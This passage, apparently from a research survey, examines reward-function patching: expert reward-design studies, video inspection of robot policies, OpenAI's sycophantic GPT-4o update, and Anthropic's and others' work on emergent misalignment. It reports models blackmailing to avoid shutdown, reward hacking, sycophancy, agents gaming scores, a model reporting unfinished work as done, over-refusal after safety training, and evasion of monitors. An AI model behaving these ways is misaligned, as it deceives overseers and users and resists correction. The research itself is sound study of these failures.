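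Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues object that inverse reward design assumes the written reward already produces nearly optimal behavior, which was not true in the tasks they studied, including the highway merge described earlier. Their repair method does not need this assumption. It corrects a reward using a person's comparisons between attempts by the current policy and attempts by a reference policy, which may be mediocre. In four simulated tasks, the repaired rewards produced better behavior than the reference policies, and by the end of training the method matched or beat every alternative they tried. But a simulated person made the comparisons, using the true reward over each complete attempt. This simulated person made some random mistakes but had no blind spots, so the experiments could not test what happens when a person fails to notice an exploit.

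## How well does inspection separate a correct reward from one that looks correct?

The danger of patching depends largely on how often designers accept a bad reward. Simulations can't measure this, because simulated designers make only the mistakes that researchers program into them. Booth and colleagues ran an early direct test with real designers, using a task small enough for a computer to work out the best possible behavior.

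They began with a survey of 24 practitioners, of whom 22 (92%) had refined their latest reward function by trial and error. To judge their rewards, 18 had watched the agent after training and 15 had plotted a measure of performance, but only two had checked what scores their reward gave to example attempts. Seven had seen an agent exploit a loophole and edited the reward to close it.

### Thirty experts and a grid

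The researchers then gave 30 experts, more than half of them doctoral students, an hour each with Hungry Thirsty, a version of the grid game Singh and colleagues had used. As in the original, a thirsty agent has to drink before it can eat, and the task metric is the number of steps without hunger, out of 200 in this version. At each step the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function for this game consists of four numbers, one for each state: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither.

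The experts also chose the training algorithm and its settings. They had better information than most designers do, because they could watch their agents and see a plot of the task metric, which in this game was the true objective.

The researchers checked each submitted reward by computing the best policy under it and comparing that policy's time without hunger with the maximum achievable. Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) led to the maximum in the easiest layout, where food and water were in neighboring corners, but only 14 (47%) did in the hardest, where they were in opposite corners.

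So 11 rewards were correct in the easy layout and wrong in the hard one. A designer who inspected only the easy layout, and judged it perfectly, would have accepted 25 rewards, of which 56% were correct. Those 25 would have included 11 of the 16 incorrect rewards, or 69%. In the earlier example of patches that only help designs pass, the figure was 50%.

The program placed the food and water at random each time an expert trained a new agent, so the experts could see more than the easy layout. But only 4 of the 12 possible placements use opposite corners. An expert who trained one agent on the final reward had a two-thirds chance of not seeing that reward tested in such a layout, and an expert who trained three had a 30% chance. Many of the faulty rewards may therefore have looked fine because the experts never saw them tested in the layout where they failed.

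### Why a longer walk makes a reward fail

One expert, P23 in the study, submitted the reward $[-0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]$. An agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns about 0.5 per step. It can also walk to the food, eat until it gets thirsty and walk back, turning around early if it gets thirsty on the way. A rough calculation, which ignores discounting and the step spent drinking, shows when the trip earns more than staying at the water.

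After a drink, the agent has ten steps on average before it is thirsty again. If the food is three steps away, it spends an average of 2.7 steps walking and 7.3 eating, then walks back for 2.7. It earns about 8.5 points in 12.7 steps, or 0.67 per step, which is more than it would earn by standing at the water. If the food is nine steps away, the agent walks for 6.1 steps, eats for 3.9 and walks back for 6.1. It then earns 0.41 per step, which is less than it would earn by staying at the water and going hungry.

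During the session, P23 correctly described this fault aloud, saying that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water. The reward P23 submitted still gave 0.5 for that state. The case for patching as sound engineering depends on designers fixing the faults they diagnose, which P23 didn't do here.

Another expert, P25, thought being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and deserved 1, while being both was worst and deserved −1. P25 also thought being only hungry was better than being only thirsty, and settled on $[-1, 0.3, -0.35, 1]$. Each number sounds sensible, but the best policy under this reward is to drink forever. Standing at the water earns 0.3 per step, while a trip to the food with a nine-step walk averages roughly zero, because every thirsty step on the way back earns −1.

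Most of the experts (83%) chose numbers as P25 did, by ranking how good each state is. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main reason that so many rewards failed to describe the task. A designer is also unlikely to find this mistake by rereading the reward, since the four numbers do rank the states in the intended order.

### Rewards that suit one training setup

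A reward can also describe the task correctly and still work only with the algorithm the designer happened to use. Booth and colleagues call this reward overfitting. Let $M_D(r)$ be the average task metric of policies trained on reward $r$ across a range of settings $D$, where a setting consists of an algorithm, its adjustable parameters and an environment. A reward $r_1$ is overfit to a narrower set $D_1$ if there is another reward $r_2$ such that

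$$M_{D_1}(r_1) > M_{D_1}(r_2) \quad \text{but} \quad M_D(r_1) < M_D(r_2).$$

In other words, $r_1$ wins where the designer tuned it and loses across the wider range.

To find out how much the setting matters, the researchers trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, ten times each, and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger during training. They repeated this with different discount factors and with different learning rates, which control how fast the agent adjusts. They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that the experts had tried. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

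| What changed | Rewards ranked | Correlation between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, the other five pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.07 means the two rankings agree on about 53.5% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Under one of the rewards, $[-1, -1, -1, 0.1]$, agents avoided hunger on about 24% of training steps with a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 3% with 0.99. The researchers confirmed this difference with 1,000 further training runs in each setting.

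The correlations probably exaggerate the problem for practical design. The ranking is based on performance throughout training, so rewards rank lower if the agent learns the right behavior slowly. Each score is an average of only ten runs, and random variation between runs makes rankings look less alike. Most of the 5,196 rewards came from trying combinations of numbers, including many that no designer would propose. Even so, a designer who watches a good policy learns about only one combination of reward and algorithm, and the same reward may do badly if a colleague later changes the discount factor.

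The experts' rewards had this problem too, by the researchers' count. Twenty-two experts had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout. The researchers retrained agents on every reward these experts had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. For 15 of the 22 experts (68%), at least one rejected reward clearly beat the submitted one with at least one algorithm.

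The most striking case is P20, who tried $[-0.1, 0.1, -0.1, 1]$ and later submitted $[-5, 15, 5, 100]$. DDQN agents trained on the earlier reward went without hunger for 138,092 of a million training steps, while those trained on the submitted reward did so for 1,031. Dividing the submitted reward by 100 gives $[-0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1]$, which is close to the earlier reward. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, so the large numbers probably disrupted DDQN's learning. Opinions about scale seem to spread by hearsay. P25 remarked, "I've heard that reward scaling is pretty important."

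But the figure of 15 in 22 includes much milder cases. A submitted reward failed if any of several rivals clearly beat it under any of three algorithms, and the threshold for a clear win was 20,000 steps out of a million, or 2 percentage points. The test also replaced the experts' own algorithms with standard ones, so P20's final reward may have worked well in P20's own setup.

### What the experiment can't say about patching

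The study used a single tiny game, Hungry Thirsty, and had no comparison group that wrote one reward and stopped. Only two of the 30 experts tried just one reward, too few to compare with the rest. The study shows that many experts who iterated ended with faulty rewards, but it doesn't show that iterating caused the faults, since their first drafts may have been worse.

The experts might have done better with less design. All the available algorithms could learn from the task metric, a reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. With two of them, PPO and A2C, this reward did better than all the others in the set of 107. Yet 97% of the experts added shaping. This is a reason to avoid unnecessary shaping, but a weaker one for tasks like stacking Lego bricks, where an agent rewarded only for success learned nothing.

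### Judging a reward without training on it

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) later tested whether practitioners can recognize a good reward by examining it. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, they asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, including some that Booth's experts had written. The practitioners also had video clips of 12 attempts, ranked from best to worst. They picked the reward that produced better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and more than half of them did no better than guessing.

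They chose correctly 93% of the time when they also saw an alignment score for each reward. The score is again Kendall's tau, this time between a person's ranking of attempts and the ranking that the reward implies. Suppose a reward gives a car 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4 points, so it ranks above staying parked, although most people would rather stay parked. If a person disagrees with the reward on this comparison but agrees on the other five, the score is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

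The score made the choice much easier partly because the researchers had built the ranking from the task metric, so the score summarized the true objective for the practitioners. A designer who based the ranking on misleading videos wouldn't have that summary.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up that was closer to a patching loop. Another 11 practitioners adjusted eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips and marked the better attempt in each. After every change, the practitioners saw the total reward their weights gave each attempt, and six of the 11 also saw the alignment score. None of them could train an agent until the experiment was over.

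Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the score and 20% of the time in the group without it. The groups were very small, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. The group without the score had five people, so its figures are possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. Those five had adjusted their weights about 50 times on average. They also had the numbers from which the score is calculated, so they had evidence of a fault but no easy way to see how the numbers added up.

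*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measures how close an automated designer's best reward in each round is to the benchmark's reference reward, which the language model never sees. Over five rounds, across 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, the two became significantly closer in one case and further apart in ten. Closeness also had almost no relation to how well the trained policy scored. A reward can evidently improve a policy without coming to resemble a known reward for the task, so a designer who compares the two learns little about which candidate to keep.

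### Rating 257 clips

The same project tested how well people can judge the trained policies by eye. It compared six published methods and two new ones on 21 simulated robot tasks. Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips of the resulting policies on a five-point scale for completion (how fully the robot did the task). For most clips they also rated naturalness (whether the robot did the task the way they expected). They didn't know which method had produced each clip.

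The tasks came from four collections. In Meta-World, a robot arm opens drawers, presses buttons and moves objects. Gym MuJoCo has simple bodies that run, hop or swim. Assistax has a care robot that feeds, bathes or scratches a patient, and HumanoidBench has a humanoid robot that walks or crawls. The table gives scores and completion ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, and the last column shows how closely the order of the clips by score matched their order by rating.

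| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

In Meta-World, where a viewer can easily see whether a drawer is open, people's ratings followed the scores closely. Ratings correlated poorly with scores on both Assistax and HumanoidBench, but for different reasons. People rated the policies well above their scores on Assistax and well below them on HumanoidBench.

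### High scores for flailing

On HumanoidBench, the fault was mostly in the benchmark. Of the 67 policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed their limbs instead of walking or crawling like a person. Of the 73 naturalness ratings, 70 were the lowest possible, and the raters gave all 73 with high confidence.

The researchers considered whether the training algorithm had simply found a very obscure behavior. They wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backward and one that rocks in place, and both earned about as much reference reward as the trained policies. The reference reward evidently allows many strange ways of moving.

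A designer who selected by benchmark score alone would have kept the flailing robots, but a few seconds of video would have been enough to reject them. Whether the flailing matters depends on the true objective. Someone who needs a robot to cross an empty room may not mind how it moves, but the average completion rating of 0.10 shows that the raters mostly thought the robots had failed at the task itself.

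### Forces that don't show on video

On Assistax, a policy scores only while the tool is at its target and pressing with suitable force. The raters saw the arm reach the patient and hold a plausible position, but from the camera's distance they often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching the target. This is probably why their ratings averaged 0.45 while the scores averaged 0.24.

The policy that pressed on a patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons is a worse case, because the main score didn't reveal the problem either. The policy earned at least 75% of the reference reward for scratching an itch, but did badly on a separate reward in Assistax that represents the patient's preferences. The simulator had the information needed to reject the policy, but a designer who relied on the video and the main score would have accepted a robot that could seriously hurt someone.

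Researchers have known for years that a camera can mislead the person watching. In 2017, Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on people's choices between pairs of video clips, and one agent learned to make a robot hand only appear to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. They did not change the training method. In the 2026 project, researchers similarly rendered some clips again after people noticed that the camera views hid the outcome.

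Such repairs work only for problems that somebody notices. White lines help a viewer judge depth, but they wouldn't have shown how hard the hand was squeezing.

The 2017 project also shows how useful inspection can be. OpenAI reports that a simulated robot learned to backflip from about 900 human choices, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick, and the resulting flip was less elegant. A backflip is easy to recognize but hard to describe in code, and nearly everything that matters about it is visible.

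### A visual judge that came second

Selecting rewards by video can work better than the Assistax figures suggest. The researchers' own method ERA-U keeps whichever reward a vision-language model rates highest, without using the benchmark score. It ranked second when they compared all eight methods by benchmark score across the 21 tasks. The top method, ERA-S, is identical except that it selects by the benchmark's reference reward.

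This is good evidence that a judge can guide a search, but ERA-U's judge received information about the simulator's state as well as images, so it wasn't limited to what a person would see. RDA, the published method ERA-U was built on, selects by video without that information, and its results were less consistent on Assistax and HumanoidBench. The researchers had also chosen ERA-U from 24 variants by checking task success on four Meta-World tasks. The ranking held when they left out all the tasks used during development, so this tuning doesn't explain the result.

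More seriously, the ranking was based on benchmark scores, which reward flailing on HumanoidBench. In the human ratings, no method, including ERA-U and ERA-S, consistently achieved both success and natural behavior on Assistax or HumanoidBench.

The judge's accuracy also fell as policies improved. People's completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.23 on average, for good and bad policies alike. The judge did about as well as people on low-scoring policies, but its average difference on high-scoring ones was about 0.42. Since ratings can't go above 1, most of that error must have come from rating good policies too low. This makes the judge least useful in the later rounds of a search, when most of the remaining candidates are good, though it is a different problem from accepting hidden exploits.

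### How large the error is

The earlier example with ten candidate rewards used arbitrary variances for the inspection error, 1 or 1/4, with the variance of quality set to 1. The clip ratings allow a rough estimate instead. If the inspection result is quality plus independent normal error, and its correlation with quality is $\rho$, then the error variance is $1/\rho^2 - 1$ and the best-looking of ten candidates has an expected quality of $1.54\rho$.

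| Tasks | Correlation | Implied error variance | Apparent quality of the best-looking of ten | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.78 | 0.64 | 1.97 | 1.20 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 0.57 | 2.1 | 2.70 | 0.88 |
| Assistax | 0.36 | 6.7 | 4.28 | 0.55 |

By this estimate, assuming a variance of 1 was too pessimistic for opening drawers and much too optimistic for scratching an arm. The table leaves out HumanoidBench because the calculation treats the benchmark score as true quality, and the flailing robots show that HumanoidBench's score is not.

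The Assistax estimate is very uncertain. Its interval runs from a correlation of 0, which would make inspection uninformative, to 0.76, which would make it nearly as good as in Meta-World. Both raters helped write the study, so they knew the tasks better than most people would. They agreed fairly well on completion (a correlation of 0.83 on the 24 clips both rated) but only moderately on naturalness (0.54 on 17 clips). A larger group of raters might produce quite different numbers.

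The researchers also chose clips to cover a wide range of scores within each task. People can tell a very bad policy from an excellent one more easily than they can rank several good ones, so the correlations may overstate how well inspection works for designers late in a patching loop. However, some of the error on Assistax is harmless. If the raters had overrated every policy by the same 0.21, they would still have picked the best one.

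These figures exclude faults that both the raters and the benchmark miss. If a robot pinched the patient's skin in a way that the cameras didn't show and the benchmark didn't measure, the ratings and scores could still agree perfectly, and the estimated inspection error would be zero.

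## Do patches to language-model training remove failures or move them?

When enough people use a language model, they can expose faults that raters and benchmarks both miss. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT when OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Besides the reward function, developers edit the examples a model learns from and the instructions it receives during training. Either kind of edit can remove a failure or merely move it to situations nobody inspects. Most of the evidence on which happens comes from the companies' own accounts.

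### An update that passed its tests

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of honesty or good advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

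Each change had looked beneficial on its own. To see how that can happen, suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.4 points above a flattering one, and two proposed changes each shift the comparison by 0.24 toward flattery. With either change alone, the candid answer still wins by 0.16. With both, the flattering answer wins by 0.08, and training reinforces it.

The combined model looked good in OpenAI's usual automated evaluations and A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new model. But none of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy. The A/B tests also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they partly measured the same approval that the new reward signal had trained the model to get. A user who enjoys flattery would raise both the model's reward and its A/B test results.

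OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release. Some said this one "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company chose the favorable numbers over these impressions and released the update on April 24 and 25. After two days of monitoring, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

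Afterwards, the company said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let behavioral problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. The sycophancy tests would catch the same failure next time. Hands-on testing probably matters more for failures nobody has named yet, because the testers had noticed something wrong without a test for it.

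The case shows that a change to the reward can improve what a company measures while making something else worse. It is weaker evidence about whether patches remove failures, because OpenAI got rid of the sycophancy mainly by going back to the old model. The company also called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report an experiment that isolated the effect of each change.

### Well behaved in conversation, less so with tools

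In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the company's production training. Models that learned to hack their rewards also began to misbehave in other ways. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior leads to broader misbehavior. In an earlier example, models trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

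*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Anthropic's attempt to remove misalignment from its models. The company applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary conversations. Misalignment then fell to zero in tests that also resembled conversations, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained in agentic tests, where a model carries out a task by using tools.

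Anthropic's researchers found the remaining misalignment because their tests included agentic scenarios and realistic sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. If they had used only conversational tests, the fix would have appeared completely successful.

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, worked better across these tests. Developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. The model is then following instructions when it hacks, so training is less likely to make it misbehave in general. This reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in Anthropic's tests, even though the tests did not include the permission to hack, and the company has started using the method to train Claude. The model still learns to hack, because the method doesn't fix the reward that encourages hacking.

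The details of the method mattered. In one variant, the researchers inserted the permission into attempts the model had already produced, then trained the model to imitate them. The resulting model was still misaligned, especially in agentic tests.

### Rehearsing the test or explaining the answer

Anthropic had found a similar gap between conversation and tool use in its released models. In fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They think that in situations this training didn't cover, the models reverted to behaving like the AI systems in their pretraining text, which included science fiction.

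They compared several patches on Claude Sonnet 4, using three tests that tempted the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate at which it did so. A token is a word or part of one.

| Added training data | Approximate size | Misaligned behavior in the traps |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar traps, which the model declines | 30 million tokens | 15% |
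| Similar traps, declined with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the last row's data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, without tools. This data looks much less like the test than the traps do, but it worked as well as the largest set of traps while using about 1/28 as much text. It also produced the best overall result on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behavior.

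Most of the benefit apparently came from the quality of the answers. Claude had rewritten each one to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Without this rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%. The model also improved faster on the traps when the researchers added descriptions of tools to their conversational training tasks and made the instructions more varied, although it never needed the tools.

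Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on trap scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't prove much. Kutasov and colleagues still consider it risky to train on scenarios that resemble the test, because the measured rate of misbehavior falls without much improvement elsewhere, and the remaining misalignment becomes harder to detect. They make an exception for narrow problems, such as a single known trick for getting around a model's safeguards, because there the observed failure is the whole problem.

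### Ten failures and a hidden benchmark

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to patch failures in small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one failure at a time. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

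The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behavior a method closed. For a benchmark $b$ with a perfect score of 1, this is

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b},$$

where the baseline is the model's score before the new training. A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.85 has closed 75% of its gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results, which punishes uneven progress. If a method closes 90% and 80% of the gap on two benchmarks but 1% on a third, the ordinary average is 57% and the geometric mean is 19%.

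The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap, with 82% for deception. These figures are somewhat inflated because each is typically the best of about 150 noisy scores, as in the earlier example of picking the best-looking of ten rewards.

The agents knew which benchmarks they were optimizing but never saw the test questions. Each failure also had an additional benchmark that the agents' instructions didn't mention, and the operating system blocked access to its data. On this hidden benchmark, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures.

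The human researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so it was no longer an independent test of those methods. For the final test they used Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios to provoke misbehavior and a judge rates the conversation. They didn't use Petri results to select methods. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length, and the gains also appeared in models up to 4.7 times larger.

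Petri's scores also give some idea of how much the last stretch of optimization helped. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, where 10 is worst. A method from the middle of the ranking lowered this to 5.4, and the winner did no better, at 5.7. On prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in the text it is processing, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, too few to establish that the later gains were illusory.

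They also ran a nearly direct test of narrow patches. A team of agents worked on prompt injection as before, but with only one benchmark to optimize. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks from the full experiment, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, meaning the model got worse on the second.

The researchers repeated this with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. Three teams of eight agents optimized one benchmark per team. All three improved on their own benchmark, but their winners' average change on the tests they had not optimized was within 0.03 points of zero. The agents could find methods that carried over, since they did so when they had to improve several benchmarks together rather than just one.

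### What the fixes cost

A patch can also replace one failure with a different one. Chen and colleagues checked for this with general tests of academic knowledge, grade-school mathematics and instruction following. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three tests was entirely below the original model's.

Scores for knowledge and mathematics mostly held up, but the score for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. These methods passed the check because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one drop could be chance, but if each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. The ten results aren't fully independent, since they share test prompts and some share a model, but a real loss is still more likely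 than chance.

A larger side effect appeared when the researchers worked on two bigger models and targeted ten failures together. In the run with a 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted method scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0, but the researchers' check rejected it because the model it produced refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 had this fault. Refusing more often is the nearest unblocked strategy when the score counts harmful answers but not unhelpful ones. The researchers had expected this and added the check in advance.

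Fixing one of the ten failures, such as deception, seldom made the model much worse on another. In the larger of the two runs, 141 of 227 submissions improved all ten at once, and in the other 116 of 340 did. Failures could still have moved to behaviors outside the ten. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the study did not measure political bias, for example, and that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

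These joint runs used Petri as the score to optimize, so it could no longer serve as an independent test. The same problem applies to another run, in which Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, had closed 72%. The two figures may be close partly because only the model repaired by Sonnet 5 was optimized for Petri.

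Some agents tried to raise their scores without improving anything. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent submitted the same method again, hoping for a luckier score. None of the methods the study reported came from the cheating attempts.

### Work that looks finished

These repairs all targeted failures that someone could score. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argued that models were improving faster at making their work look good than at making it good, especially in areas where quality is hard to check. This is one researcher's judgment from experience, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, not a measurement. The researcher's use was also unusual, often leaving the models to work alone for long periods on very difficult tasks, and the researcher expected ordinary programming to show the problem much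 less.

In this account, Opus 4.5 regularly left out the harder parts of large tasks and reported that it had finished. When asked directly whether it had followed all its instructions, it typically admitted that it hadn't. Having a second copy of the model review the work helped, but a misleading write-up could persuade the reviewer too. Runs in which the model cheated sometimes looked better than honest runs that achieved more. The essay attributes this to training in which graders reward apparent success on tasks they can't check properly.

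Opus 4.5 scored zero on Anthropic's blackmail tests, but a model that never blackmails anyone may still exaggerate what it has done. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack when its training encourages hacking. The Redwood essay gives about a 70% chance that the behavior will be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, but predicts that similar problems will persist where even experts struggle to judge the work.

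### Whether broad patches remove failures

These cases suggest that a failure tends to go away when the patch covers varied situations or acts on the cause, and that it can persist elsewhere when the patch covers only what the developers checked. The experiment with single benchmarks is the strongest evidence, because the number of benchmarks changed while the agents and training budget stayed much the same. Anthropic's repair of its hacking models supports the second point. The sycophantic update mainly shows what happens when nobody checks for a failure at all.

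Three cases can't establish how often this happens. Two come from Anthropic, and both companies were judging their own models. The cases also exclude failures nobody has found yet, which matter most for hidden exploits. Training a model against a monitor can also teach it to avoid detection while still misbehaving.

Concluding that a patch removed the cause of a failure because it works in new situations also risks circular reasoning. The advice data in *Teaching Claude Why* contained only conversations, but its effects carried over to tasks with tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this is because the data taught ethical reasoning, and the ablation supports them, but they admit that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

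More recent experiments count against the reassuring half of the pattern, because mixing in varied, harmless data hid misalignment without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary test questions. The rate was 25% when the model was instructed to format its answers like code.

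The same researchers also trained on insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful answers, which is closer to how a developer would patch a failure. Misaligned answers almost disappeared from the ordinary test. With the coding instruction, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, a much lower rate than in the preceding experiment.

Inoculation prompting could also leave a trigger behind. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on ordinary examples and a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography. When tested with the formatting used in those answers, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. When the training included an instruction to adopt an unexpected character in roleplay, seven of ten models claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers. But repeating that instruction during the test raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even telling the models *never* to adopt unexpected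 characters often made them claim to be Hitler.

In these small experiments, the models imitated deliberately bad examples, and the researchers did not test full reinforcement learning. They separately tested two features of Anthropic's training, and each reduced the effect. When the examples were deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's cut misalignment under the original instruction from 21.6% to 11.6%. Including written reasoning reduced misalignment in another model. Anthropic's version of inoculation may therefore leave less misalignment than these experiments suggest, but they don't show that it leaves none.

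*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that training on examples of good behavior in one area, such as privacy, made models behave worse in that same area. After privacy training, one small Llama model gave misaligned answers to 31.2% of the privacy questions. After training on physical safety instead, the rate was 13%. This result is harder to fit into the pattern because the failure was in the area the patch targeted, and a general test of alignment might have missed it.

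A developer therefore has reason to test a patch both in situations unlike the ones it covered and in situations that share incidental details with the training data, such as its formatting. Dubiński and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't know what was in the data is unlikely to guess which details matter. The people who wrote the patch know what it contained, so they are better placed to look for those details.

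## Do held-out checks stay informative when designers keep patching?

The effects of a patch can depend on small details of its training data, so a test that helped shape the patch is a poor guide to what the patch missed. A held-out check avoids this problem because its results are not used to write or patch the reward. But held-out checks often become less informative as people base decisions on them. This happened to the hidden benchmark in Chen and colleagues' experiments, even though no model had trained on it.

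### What a second check adds

In MacDermott's example, the first test passes 90 good designs and 90 bad ones out of 1,000, so a design that passes has a 50% chance of being good. Suppose the team has a second check, never used before, that also passes 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first test. It passes 81 of the 90 remaining good designs and 9 of the 90 remaining bad ones, so a design that passes both has a 90% chance of being good.

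But the 90 bad designs have all passed one test they should have failed, and they may pass a similar test for the same reason. If 70% of them pass the second check, 63 bad designs remain alongside the 81 good ones, and the chance that a remaining design is good is only 56%. The team might miss this problem if it measured the second check's accuracy on all 900 bad designs, because the check would still pass only 10% of them if it passed just 27 of the 810 that had failed the first test.

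For the robot that scratches a patient's arm, a second camera would probably be the 70% kind of check. A force sensor would be closer to the 10% kind, because a policy whose pressure doesn't show on camera isn't particularly likely to get past a sensor. A team could measure how much two checks overlap by patching against one until the designs pass, then counting how often the other still finds the fault.

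Reuse weakens the second check in much the same way as overlap. If the team patches every design that fails and tests it again, more of the bad designs will pass. Once they pass as often as the good ones, the check adds no information and the chance is back to 50%.

### How much reuse weakens a test

How fast a check wears out depends on how much its answers reveal. Suppose the check is a fixed set of 1,000 test episodes, each of which a policy either completes or fails. The measured success rate $\hat p$ estimates $p$, the true rate over all the situations that the episodes represent. If the episodes are independent and had no influence on the policy, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error $\tau$:

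$$P\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \tau\big) \le 2e^{-2n\tau^2}.$$

With $n = 1{,}000$, the right-hand side equals 5% when $\tau = \sqrt{\ln(40)/2000} \approx 0.043$, so the designer can be 95% confident that the measured rate is within 4.3 percentage points of the true one.

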